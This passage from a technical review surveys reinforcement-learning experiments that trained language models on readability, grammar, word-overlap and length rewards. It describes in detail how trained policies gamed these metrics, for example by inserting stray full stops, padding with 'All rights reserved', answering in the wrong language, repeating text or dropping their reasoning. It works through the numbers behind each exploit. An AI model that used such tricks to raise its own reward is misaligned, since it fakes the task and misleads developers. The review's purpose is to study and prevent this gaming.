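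UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) describes a lease revised for tenants with low incomes and limited reading skills. The writers changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which scored better on every formula. When the heading is scored alone, the change lowers FKGL by almost 18 grades, because the two words have four syllables instead of seven. Most of the revisions worked well when the team tested them with readers, but this one failed. The adults in the test had experience of the world that a child with the same reading level would lack, and syllable counts don't measure that experience.

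Automated essay graders are open to much cruder exploits. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students on a program that turned a few keywords into nonsensical essays full of long words, and commercial graders gave them high marks. Such graders usually learn their weights from human marks, so they aren't strictly rule-based, but they also relied on surface features that good essays tend to share.

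### Choosing a metric by its agreement

If agreement varies so much between metrics, a developer could measure it first and use only the metric that agrees best. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *ALARM*, with a method of the same name. They compared the metrics with scores from UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model that scores overall quality, rather than with the judgments of human readers.

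One of the two tasks was translating European Parliament proceedings from Spanish into English. The candidate metrics were grammar errors found by LanguageTool, Lingua's confidence that the text was in English, and a readability score from the Textstat library. The other task was answering questions at length, where the candidates were token count and three learned models that scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

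For the agreement test, the model generated two outputs for each prompt before reinforcement learning, one by always choosing the most probable next token and the other by sampling tokens as it would during training. A metric's inconsistency was the percentage of pairs it ranked in the opposite order from the learned reward, excluding pairs that the learned reward scored equally. Grammar had the lowest inconsistency in translation, and factual accuracy had the lowest in question answering.

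The grammar result may be partly due to how the test counts ties. If neither translation has a detected error, the grammar score rates them equally and so can't disagree with the learned reward. This was probably common, since after training the translations averaged about 37 tokens and 1.2% of tokens had errors, or less than one error for every two translations. The test also compared the model's most probable output with a random sample, which is likely to be sloppier. A metric can do well on this test by detecting sloppiness and still be unable to distinguish between two careful translations.

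During training, ALARM added the grammar score to the learned reward only when a translation was already good, meaning that its learned reward was at least half a standard deviation above average. About 30% of the original model's samples reached this threshold. LanguageTool gave −1 to each token with an error and 0 to every other token, and the function 1/(1 + e^−x) turned these into 0.27 and 0.5. All the additions were therefore positive, so a translation always gained by crossing the threshold.

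This design also meant that a policy could gain more by adding words than by fixing grammar. The additions accumulate over the tokens, so one more correct token adds 0.5, while correcting an error adds only 0.23. However, the average length rose only from 36.7 tokens with the learned reward alone to 37.0 with ALARM, perhaps because padding would have pushed translations back below the threshold.

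Lai and colleagues compared ALARM with three other training methods. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ALARM won, excluding ties, with the spread over three runs. The LLM judge, gpt-3.5-turbo, compared each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

| ALARM compared with | Learned reward as judge | Fewer grammar errors | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
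| Learned reward alone | 51.70 ± 0.66 | 57.80 ± 4.29 | 51.03 ± 1.70 |
| Grammar score alone | 52.93 ± 0.16 | 57.53 ± 5.29 | 52.15 ± 2.09 |
| Sum of both, no threshold | 51.74 ± 0.15 | 59.37 ± 4.58 | 52.02 ± 3.05 |

The first row shows the effect of adding the grammar score. With the LLM as judge, the result is indistinguishable from a tie. The gain is clearer when the learned reward model is the judge, but that model also supplied most of the training signal. Even the grammar advantage is doubtful, because the average error rate was 1.203% both with ALARM and with the learned reward alone.

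Choosing the most consistent metric didn't help much either. Lai and colleagues put each metric, including length, above the threshold in turn and compared the resulting translation models with one another. The LLM judge picked the grammar model in 50.61% of comparisons and the readability model in 50.59%, with spreads of more than a point.

In question answering, the LLM judge preferred ALARM to the learned reward alone in 59.06% of comparisons, but the added score came from a learned model of factual accuracy. The same task also shows that a learned reward can be a misleading standard. When the added score favoured longer answers, the resulting model won 51.67% of comparisons according to the learned reward, almost as many as the factual-accuracy version, but only 44.84% according to the LLM judge.

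The run trained on the grammar score alone comes closest to testing the main concern about rule-based rewards, that the policy will exploit them. An empty translation would have earned a perfect score, yet the policy hadn't collapsed after about 13,000 translations. Its translations averaged 36.5 tokens, and their average learned reward was 0.908, compared with 0.919 for training on the learned reward. The policy had also barely improved its grammar, with an error rate of 1.190%. Because there were so few errors to begin with, most translations probably got the same score and gave the policy little to learn from. The run was also short, at roughly 400 batches of 32.

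### Why agreement can disappear under optimisation

An agreement study measures how a metric's score and quality vary together in a particular collection of texts. Training rewards high scores and may produce texts unlike any in that collection. Even if the relationship between score and quality stays the same, a weak correlation limits the gain in quality. With a correlation of 0.30, as for ROUGE, and a linear relationship, a summary that scores two standard deviations above average is expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality. The rest of its high score is error, and selecting for high scores also selects for that error.

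Training can also change how well a metric agrees with readers. Short sentences correlate with readable text partly because writers who use them often also order their ideas carefully and explain their terms. A policy can shorten its sentences without doing either, as Tanprasert and Kauchak did by inserting full stops at random. Ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem, because people rarely write that way. A metric could agree with readers on every text in a study and still give its highest score to a string of one-word sentences such as "Sea. Salt. Rain. Rock."

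Low agreement is therefore a good reason to reject a metric, though high agreement is only weak evidence that it can be trusted. Lai and colleagues tested agreement only on the starting model. A developer could get better evidence by repeating the test on the policy's new outputs during training. The repeated test would need human readers, or at least a judge not used in the reward, because a learned reward model may share the metric's mistakes, as it seems to have done with long answers.

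## Training experiments with readability, grammar and word-overlap scores

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one version of a news summariser on ROUGE alone. It scored highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L of the versions they compared, but people found its summaries the hardest to read. Most later experiments combine a metric with other rewards. Whether the text stays readable depends largely on whether those rewards measure what the metric misses.

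### Summaries trained on ROUGE

The team started with a model trained by imitation to predict each next word of the human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then trained one version further using reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and another using both this reward and more imitation. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the human-written one, even if other words come in between. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

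| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The most common fault in the ROUGE-only summaries was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a motor race began with two sound sentences and finished "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, higher than the summaries of the same article from imitation alone (41.58) and the mixed version (44.00).

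Such endings can raise a summary's ROUGE score. If the summary has C words, the reference has R words and M of them match, the balanced score that Paulus and colleagues report is 2M/(C + R). Adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of adding a match is more than half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, that threshold is about 20%, which a stray "in" or "and" could plausibly exceed. When the team also tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

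Adding imitation fixed the problem because it penalises words that are unlikely in a human summary, and "In. . . And." is very unlikely. The mixed version kept only about two-fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L but got the best ratings for both readability and relevance. However, this fix needs human-written examples of the task, and many developers use metrics because they have none. The policy was also a small network that had learned to write only from these news summaries, so the result shows that a ROUGE reward can cause this problem, but not how easily it would do so in a modern language model.

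### How full stops lower a reading grade

ROUGE at least compares the output with something a person wrote. A readability formula looks at the output alone, which makes it easier to exploit. Take this sentence, which has 16 words and 24 syllables: "The rover has sent a new panorama of the dusty planet back to scientists on Earth." Its FKGL is

0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 8.35

Four extra full stops turn it into five sentences: "The rover has. Sent a new. Panorama of the dusty. Planet back to. Scientists on Earth." The average sentence now has 3.2 words, and the grade is

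0.39 × 3.2 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 3.36

Adding full stops has lowered the text's grade level by five school years without changing any words. Getting the same drop from shorter words would mean cutting the 24 syllables to about 17, so that nearly every word had only one. Adding full stops is much easier, and a policy that samples many variants is likely to produce that change first.

In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) designed a reward to prevent this. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler language. The model wrote eight versions of each paragraph, and the training algorithm compared them, much as GRPO does. The reward had four parts, each between 0 and 1.

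The simplicity part of the reward combined FKGL with word frequency. The FKGL score was highest at a target grade, not at the lowest possible one, and fell steadily on both sides of the target. For a paragraph between grades 4 and 12, the ideal drop was 1.9 less than half the original grade, so a grade 10 paragraph should come down to 6.9. Laban and colleagues fitted this rule to 40,000 pairs of paragraphs from Newsela, a project in which educators rewrite news for different school grades. The frequency score worked the same way. It was highest when the new words were more common than the ones they replaced by a set amount, which rewarded changes such as "vigorous" to "strong".

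For fluency, a language model measured how probable the text was, and a classifier estimated whether a person had written it. The team kept retraining the classifier because a fixed language model has flaws that a policy can learn to exploit, for example by changing capital letters. For salience, another model tried to fill in blanks in the original paragraph using the rewrite. Finally, guardrails set the reward to zero if the rewrite was shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.5 times the original's length, or if it named a person, place or organisation that the original didn't.

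Laban and colleagues multiplied the component scores together to get the reward. Suppose a string of fragments scores 0.9 for simplicity, 0.9 for salience and 0.05 for fluency, while a decent rewrite scores 0.6 on all three. Averaging would put the fragments slightly ahead, at 0.62 to 0.60, but multiplying gives the fragments 0.04 and the rewrite 0.22.

They then trained a version without the fluency part. Its rewrite of a paragraph about a Mars rover began "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of.." A target grade limits how far a policy can push the metric, since text that is too simple also loses marks, but it doesn't check whether the full stops are in sensible places. A hand count puts the original paragraph at about grade 11.4, the target at about 7.6, and the fragments at about 7.0, because they keep the long words. The fragments would have earned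 roughly 0.84 out of 1 for their grade.

The automatic evaluation did not expose the problem either, and a developer who relied on it would have picked the broken model, the version without fluency. That version scored higher than the full one on SARI (0.718 to 0.709) and BLEU (0.611 to 0.526). It also lowered the Lexile score, a commercial readability measure that was not part of the reward, in 95% of paragraphs, compared with 72% for the full version.

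The full version did help readers. In a test with four news articles, people took an average of 142.6 seconds to answer comprehension questions correctly after reading its text, compared with 174.0 seconds for the originals, and needed about as many attempts. The rewrites were 13% shorter, which explains some of the difference. After a correction for length, readers were about 6% faster than expected with the rewrites and 15% faster with the Newsela versions by human editors.

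### Scientific abstracts and short sentences

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, with a larger model and a KL penalty. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to rewrite scientific abstracts for the general public. Their first reward was the Automated Readability Index (ARI), which resembles FKGL but counts characters instead of syllables. In pilot runs with ARI as the only reward, the model often compressed abstracts too far, sometimes into one sentence.

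They replaced ARI with two separate rewards. One was based on how often each word occurs in Wikipedia, so that "big" earned more than "colossal". The other favoured short sentences but had a small weight. When they raised that weight to 0.5, the model began adding short, meaningless phrases such as "All rights reserved" to its abstracts within a few hundred steps. Adding that phrase as a separate sentence to an abstract of six 20-word sentences lowers the average sentence length from 20 words to 17.6.

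Another of these phrases, "(PsycINFO Database Record)", already appeared in the model's output before reinforcement learning, and training made it more common. This fits Moya and colleagues' theory of how accepted errors spread, but "All rights reserved" and "(show more)" appeared only during training. Wang and colleagues tried to suppress such endings by adding a reward based on how much word frequency varied between sentences, but this had limited success. Keeping the sentence-length weight at 0.2 or below delayed the problem.

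At these low weights, the best run lowered the average ARI from 15.5 to 12.5, or from college to high-school level. A model trained on ARI reached almost the same score, 12.6, but mostly by shortening its sentences, while its words were not significantly more common than before. The models with the two separate rewards used words that were 1.6 to 2.2 times as frequent, which is closer to what a lay reader of a scientific abstract needs.

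Both results depend on when training stopped. Readability scores on the validation set tended to level off and then fall rapidly as the text got worse, and the team reported the version saved just before the fall. They closely read only ten of each model's test abstracts and found the language mostly good. The experiment shows that a careful developer can stop training in time, but it doesn't show that the reward is safe.

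A learned reward can do part of this monitoring. In *Health Text Simplification*, Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024) combined FKGL with a small model trained to distinguish original cancer-information texts from versions simplified by nurses. Health experts preferred the output of the team's best models to GPT-4's. The team left word frequency out of a baseline reward because some rare medical words are necessary.

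### Translations in the wrong language

Adding a second reward does little to prevent exploits if the first outweighs it. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, a readability score for Japanese.

Ordinary GRPO training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average jReadability from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it simplified the English sentence without translating it and scored 0.99 for readability. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

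The same thing happened in Chinese, where the share of the Llama model's translations that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after GRPO. The readability score for Chinese was TRank, a trained multilingual scorer, so only the Japanese result concerns a formula. The similarity of the two failures suggests that both happened because neither score checked whether the text was in the right language.

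BLEURT should have counteracted this, since an English sentence is a poor match for a Japanese reference, but GRPO gave it too little weight. GRPO adds up the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward that varies most within a group dominates. Ichihara and colleagues proved that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For example, if two rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. The second reward has little influence, even if the developer considers it more important.

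Their remedy, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them. Both correlations in the example then become 1/√2, or 0.71. The table shows the results for the Llama model on Chinese, with and without a second remedy. This second remedy patched the readability reward to heavily penalise any output that a language identifier did not recognise as Chinese.

| Training | Not Chinese, no patch | Not Chinese, with patch | Judge prefers it to the original model, no patch | Judge prefers it, with patch |
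|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 14.7% | – | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Either remedy was enough by itself. The patch is simpler and just as effective, but someone has to see the failure before writing it. Normalisation's main advantage is that it doesn't require this knowledge. However, it doesn't improve a bad metric. It gives every reward equal influence, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge is a poor choice when one reward is less reliable than another.

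The damage also varied between models. Sarashina, a Japanese model, lost some BLEURT under ordinary GRPO (0.66 to 0.62), but the judge still preferred it to its starting point in 66.0% of comparisons. When the team sampled six translations per prompt instead of two, jReadability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64, probably because larger groups give the policy more chances to find text that scores well on the dominant reward. The preference judgments all come from one LLM, since the team ran no human evaluation.

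### A parser as a grammar reward

Experiments with grammar scores are rarer. In the grammar-only run by Lai and colleagues, the translation model hardly changed because it made few detectable errors to begin with. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve the grammar of small models that had more to learn, in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Developers have few human preference judgements for these languages, but they do have parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

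The Icelandic parser, Greynir, uses an explicit grammar and rejects sentences with the wrong case or agreement. The Danish and Norwegian parsers were trained on sentences annotated by linguists. They often accept agreement errors, so they test clause structure more than correctness. None of the three parsers was trained on judgements of text quality.

For Danish and Norwegian the reward was

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m)

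where c is the share of sentences that parse, d measures how deeply their structure is nested, and m is the variety of words within a moving window of 20. A valid sentence needed a main verb, a subject and at least five tokens, and a text without any valid sentence got −1. "Sea. Salt. Rain. Rock.", the ideal text according to FKGL, would get the lowest possible score here.

The training method also differed from GRPO. The model wrote 8 or 16 continuations of each prompt, and a good one and a poor one were chosen by their reward scores. If the scores were far enough apart, the pair went into a training set for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one. The model wrote all the texts for a round before training on them, so it could not keep adjusting to the reward during the round.

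Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues then ran three automatic checks for reward hacking:

- The reward parser's acceptance rate is more than 0.20 above a quality score from Stanza, a second parser with different training data that plays no part in the reward.
- Word variety has fallen by more than 0.10 from the original model.
- More than 15% of the four-word sequences in a text are repeats.

In Danish, the share of outputs with at least one valid sentence rose from 69.0% to 96.9% after four rounds, and none of the checks raised a flag. The pass rate measured by Stanza rose from 86% to 99% by the second round. Native speakers preferred the trained model in 69% of non-tied comparisons. Removing parts of the reward did raise flags. Without the word-variety term, the fourth-round model still passed the reward parser 98.5% of the time, but the gap to Stanza grew to 0.22 and the model became much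 worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. With a pass/fail score from the parser instead of the graded score, the pass rate stayed at 69.0% and the gap reached 0.29.

The Icelandic results are harder to interpret. Stanza was trained on Icelandic texts from the 10th to 18th centuries, so even the original model had a gap of 0.465, which made the first check useless. The team instead flagged a model if Greynir's pass rate rose while Stanza's fell below the original model's.

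| Icelandic model | Greynir (reward) | Stanza (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Score-weighted online DPO | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| SAGA, one round | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| SAGA, two rounds | 85.4% | 72.0% |

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues conclude that the two online methods, which keep sampling new text during training, exploited the reward and that SAGA did not. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears. The Stanza figures come from 400 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about four points, and GRPO's fell by only one point. SAGA's second round also meets the rule for a flag, although the paper doesn't flag it. The benefit of the first round is better supported, because native speakers preferred its output in 80% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Oddly, on a five-point scale, they rated its fluency half a point higher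 than before but its grammar only 0.01 higher.

Training also made the model worse at finding facts in a passage, a skill that none of the three checks measures. Its share of exactly correct answers on an Icelandic reading-comprehension test fell from 24.5% to 14.3%, even though its text became more fluent.

### Rewards for adding more words

Unlike readability formulas, which favour cutting, some metrics favour padding. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video clip. The reward compared the list with human labels using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotion words, so that "joyful" could match "happy". Synonyms in the list did not affect the score, and each extra word had some chance of matching a label, so the model learned to write long, redundant lists. The team had removed the KL penalty because it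 was holding back performance, which left nothing to keep the lists short.

They tried three penalties on lists longer than the human one. If the list has A words and the human labels have B, the reward is multiplied by 1/(A − B + 1), by B/A, or by log B/log A. For a list of nine words where people gave three, the factors are 0.14, 0.33 and 0.50. (With a single human label the last factor is zero for any longer list, which makes the mildest penalty the harshest.)

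All three penalties stopped the padding, and the accuracy score fell only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to between 67.44 and 68.05 with one. Nearly all of the padding had therefore done nothing to raise the score. The strictest penalty made the reward decline during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two.

A reward for medical explanations rests even more on surface features. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, wanted a model with 7 billion parameters to give fuller answers to health questions. Their reward adds four terms:

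- the number of words divided by 50, up to a maximum of 1
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- 0.3 if the text contains a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark
- −0.3 if the text has fewer than five words

Fifty different, unrelated words in any order score 1 for length and 1 for variety. A full stop at the end adds 0.3, which brings the total to the maximum of 2.3. A good explanation of the same length would score less because it has to repeat words such as "the" and "of". The reward does not depend on the question or on whether the medical advice is right, as the paper acknowledges.

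The reward range and training rewards that the paper reports don't fit its formula. It gives the range as roughly 0.01 to 1.3, and the training rewards are near 0.01 in many early steps and later average about 0.5. Under the formula, even the one-word answer "Yes" scores 0.72, and the original model's answers, which averaged 34.2 tokens with a variety of 0.42, should have scored about 1.4. The team may have used a different reward from the one they describe, so the experiment is weak evidence about this formula.

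The training did not produce word lists. On 100 test prompts, the average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and variety rose to 0.55. Mishra and colleagues compared five examples by hand and found the new answers better organised and more explicit about warning signs. The researchers saw no loss of accuracy, but no clinician checked the answers, and they did not run a medical benchmark. Longer answers with more distinct advice can also contain more errors.

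### Which runs degenerated

| Run | What else shaped the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE only | Nothing | Broken sentences at the end |
| Paulus and colleagues, mixed | Imitation of human summaries | Most readable version |
| Laban and colleagues, no fluency part | Target grade, content score, guardrails | Fragments throughout |
| Laban and colleagues, full reward | The same, plus fluency | Readable text that helped readers |
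| Wang and colleagues, ARI only | KL penalty | Over-compressed abstracts, then collapse |
| Ichihara and colleagues, Llama with GRPO | A learned translation score with too little influence | Output in the wrong language |
| Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues, Danish, full reward | Word variety, pairs chosen in advance | Better grammar, no flags |
| Lian and colleagues, no length penalty | Nothing that limited length | Padded lists |
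| Mishra and colleagues | Strong KL penalty, short run | Longer, fluent answers |

The number of extra rewards doesn't explain the pattern. The version of *Keep it Simple* that wrote fragments still had a target grade, a content score and two guardrails, but none of them measured whether a sentence was complete. Adding that measurement fixed the problem. The Llama translator already had the right second reward, which only needed more influence.

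The KL penalty also depends on how far the exploit is from the model's normal writing. Suppose the medical model had learned always to write one particular list of 50 words, each of which had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the original model. The KL divergence would be 50 × ln(1,000), or about 345. At the starting coefficient of 0.5, the penalty would be about 173, while the reward would rise by less than 1. The Llama model's shift from 14.7% to 68.7% non-Chinese output could produce a KL divergence as low as 0.75, since it already wrote such text fairly often. "All rights reserved" is also a familiar phrase at the end of an abstract. A KL penalty is therefore good at preventing word salad but does little to prevent ordinary text in the wrong place.

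The medical run may also have avoided problems because it was short, at about 170 steps with four prompts each. When Wang and colleagues put too much weight on sentence length, the generated abstracts read well at first and began to deteriorate only after a few hundred steps.

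## Training experiments with length rewards

Developers usually combine a length reward with a reward for correct answers, either to encourage longer reasoning on hard problems or to save computing time. The result depends on how the reward or penalty for each token compares with that token's effect on accuracy.

### Rewarding longer reasoning

Models often solve more problems when they write out their reasoning before answering. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions by a stronger model, then trained it to reason this way on competition mathematics. At first the reward was 1 for a correct answer, regardless of length. The responses still grew until many hit the limit of 14,336 tokens, and accuracy fell because those responses never reached an answer.

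The team then made the reward depend on both correctness and length. For a response of L tokens it is

reward = end + ½ × (start − end) × (1 + cos(πL / 14,336))

where "start" is the reward at zero tokens and "end" is the reward at the limit. (The formula printed in the paper has these two the wrong way round, judging by the paper's own description.) The reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as the response gets longer, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10.

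| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |

This encourages the model to be brief on problems it can solve and to keep trying on the others, and it made both length and accuracy steadier. But it also rewards padding. Lengthening a response from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens raises the reward by about 7.1 if the answer is wrong and lowers it by only 0.7 if the answer is right. If the extra tokens don't affect the answer, padding raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 10/11, or about 91%.

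With enough training, the model did start to pad its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues added a penalty of 0.05 for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. The reward for a wrong answer rises by at most 0.0011 per additional token, so exact repetition now lowered the total reward. The run with the penalty produced shorter responses and scored better on the test benchmarks than a run without it.

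Performance also depended on how training spread the penalty for a repetition over earlier tokens. When all earlier tokens were penalized equally, the model solved 55.7% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of competition questions. When the penalty shrank by 0.1% per token of distance from the repetition, the model solved 58.0%. Results also improved on two of the other three benchmarks.

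Changing one word in every 40 tokens is enough to avoid the repetition penalty. The penalty also can't offset a reward that strongly favours length. In another run, the reward for a correct answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, and responses grew explosively despite the penalty.

A fixed length bonus can cause problems much earlier in training. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts, using a reward that included 1 point for a response between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 otherwise. The model sometimes padded its responses with line breaks or repeated the same reasoning step. It could then collapse suddenly and never recover, because the filler still earned the length reward.

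Sinha and colleagues replaced the single threshold with two steps, so that a response earned 0.5 once it reached 100 tokens and 1 once it passed 150. A response with more than five line breaks in a row earned nothing for length. They added the lower step to lengthen responses gradually. Ordinary GRPO always divides by the standard deviation, which would have scaled the smaller bonus back up, but Chart-RVR uses a variant that divides only when the standard deviation is above 1. If two of four answers earn the bonus and the rewards are otherwise equal, those two get an advantage of 0.25 when the bonus is 0.5, and an advantage of 0.5 when it is 1.

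The line-break rule stops one kind of filler but doesn't detect repeated steps. Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse and the fix without giving figures, so it isn't clear how much each change helped.

### When shortening pays

Many developers want shorter reasoning. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Token Length* that reasoning models can write thousands of tokens in reply to "What is 2+3?" The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token.

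Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that they had already fine-tuned to reason through school arithmetic. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. On the GSM8K test set, the averages imply these rewards:

- Before training: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147
- After 30 steps: 0.416 − 0.005 × 48.2 = 0.175
- After 50 steps: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

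The model's accuracy fell by a third while its average reward rose by about 40%. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, the same as in *DeepSeekMath*, didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

The general rule is simple. If accuracy is A, the average length is L and each token costs λ, the average reward is A − λL. Shortening responses from L₁ to L₂ while accuracy falls from A₁ to A₂ raises the reward if

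(A₁ − A₂) / (L₁ − L₂) < λ

The left-hand side is the accuracy lost per token removed. On GSM8K it was 0.183 / 49.0 = 0.0037, which is less than the penalty of 0.005 per token. If the penalty had been 0.003 per token, the same change would have lowered the average reward from 0.304 to 0.268.

Xie and colleagues tested the same model on three other sets of arithmetic problems. The table compares the model before training and after 50 steps.

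| Test set | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy lost per token removed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | 0.0012 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.0037 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.0043 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.0059 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Shortening responses raised the reward most on the hardest problems, where the model had long responses to cut and little accuracy to lose. On MultiArith, the easiest set, the final model received a slightly lower reward than the original. The model seems to have learned to be brief in general, even where that didn't raise the reward.

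The reward also does little to preserve the model's reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained another copy of the base model to answer directly, and it solved 21.2% of GSM8K. Ignoring the small penalty for the tokens in its answers, this copy would earn 0.212, about the same as the model after 50 steps and well above the 0.147 that the original model earned with its reasoning.

### Responses without reasoning

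Wu and colleagues saw reasoning disappear when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an existing method called ShorterBetter. This method samples several responses to a question, takes the length of the shortest correct one as the target, and penalises longer responses. The target has no lower limit, so a lucky guess without reasoning can bring it close to zero.

Accuracy on MATH-500 held steady for the first 200 steps, then declined as the responses kept getting shorter. The thinking section, where the model is supposed to reason before it answers, eventually contained only a blank line. In the paper's main comparison, however, a ShorterBetter model solved 90.4% of MATH-500 with an average of 1,086 tokens, while the starting model solved 91.8% with 4,053. The method can therefore shorten responses with little loss of accuracy if training stops in time.

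Reasoning can also disappear without a length penalty. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. The reward was 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus a format reward between −1 and 1. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still got the format reward.

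The team then penalised responses of fewer than 600 characters and increased the KL coefficient tenfold. The model now repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. The minimum length had made the responses longer without restoring the reasoning, much as in *Chart-RVR*.

It is debatable whether dropping the reasoning is a failure if accuracy holds. Mule and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders, so guessing would give about 25%. They reported 72.7% for this kind of run, without separating the versions with and without the length penalty. A model fine-tuned to give only the prediction reached 77.1%, the best result. A developer who needs only the prediction would save tokens by leaving out the reasoning, but Mule and colleagues wanted a model that could explain its predictions, so for them its absence was a failure.

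Reasoning clearly helps on arithmetic, where direct answers scored 21.2%. Accuracy can also hold on one test while falling on others. The ShorterBetter model that lost only 1.4 points on MATH-500 fell from 52.0% to 45.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also fell from 53.3% to 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), though that is only three questions out of 30. To find out whether shorter reasoning is harmless, developers therefore need to test it on harder and less familiar questions than those used in training.

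### What each remedy leaves open

Some length penalties make the problem worse because the incentive to cut each additional token grows as the response gets shorter. O1-Pruner, another method in Wu and colleagues' comparison, adds a reward equal to the average response length divided by the length of the current response. If the average is 1,000 tokens, a response of 500 tokens earns 2, one of 250 earns 4 and one of 100 earns 10. The O1-Pruner model used 2,574 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 14,839 for the starting model, but it solved half as many problems.

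Applying a length penalty only to correct answers avoids rewarding the model for giving up early when every answer to a question is wrong. If the penalty applies to all answers, four wrong answers of 60, 80, 100 and 120 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 under GRPO, so training favours the shortest. If it applies only to correct answers, all four get the same reward and the question has no effect on training.

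Wu and colleagues' own method, Step Pruner, follows a similar principle. It gives wrong answers no credit for being short, and it skips questions that the model always gets wrong. Removing the first rule lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.0% to 88.0%, and removing the second lowered it to 78.4%.

Xie and colleagues also apply the length penalty only to correct answers in their main method. If they had done so in the GSM8K test at 0.005 per token, and if right and wrong answers were equally long, the shortening would have lowered the average reward from 0.328 to 0.304. At 0.01 per token, it would have raised the average reward from 0.116 to 0.251. Whether this remedy works therefore depends on the size of the penalty per token.

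Penalising length only in correct answers also favours guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.0025 per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. If a yes-or-no question takes 200 tokens of reasoning to answer with 90% accuracy, reasoning earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, while guessing immediately earns about 0.5.

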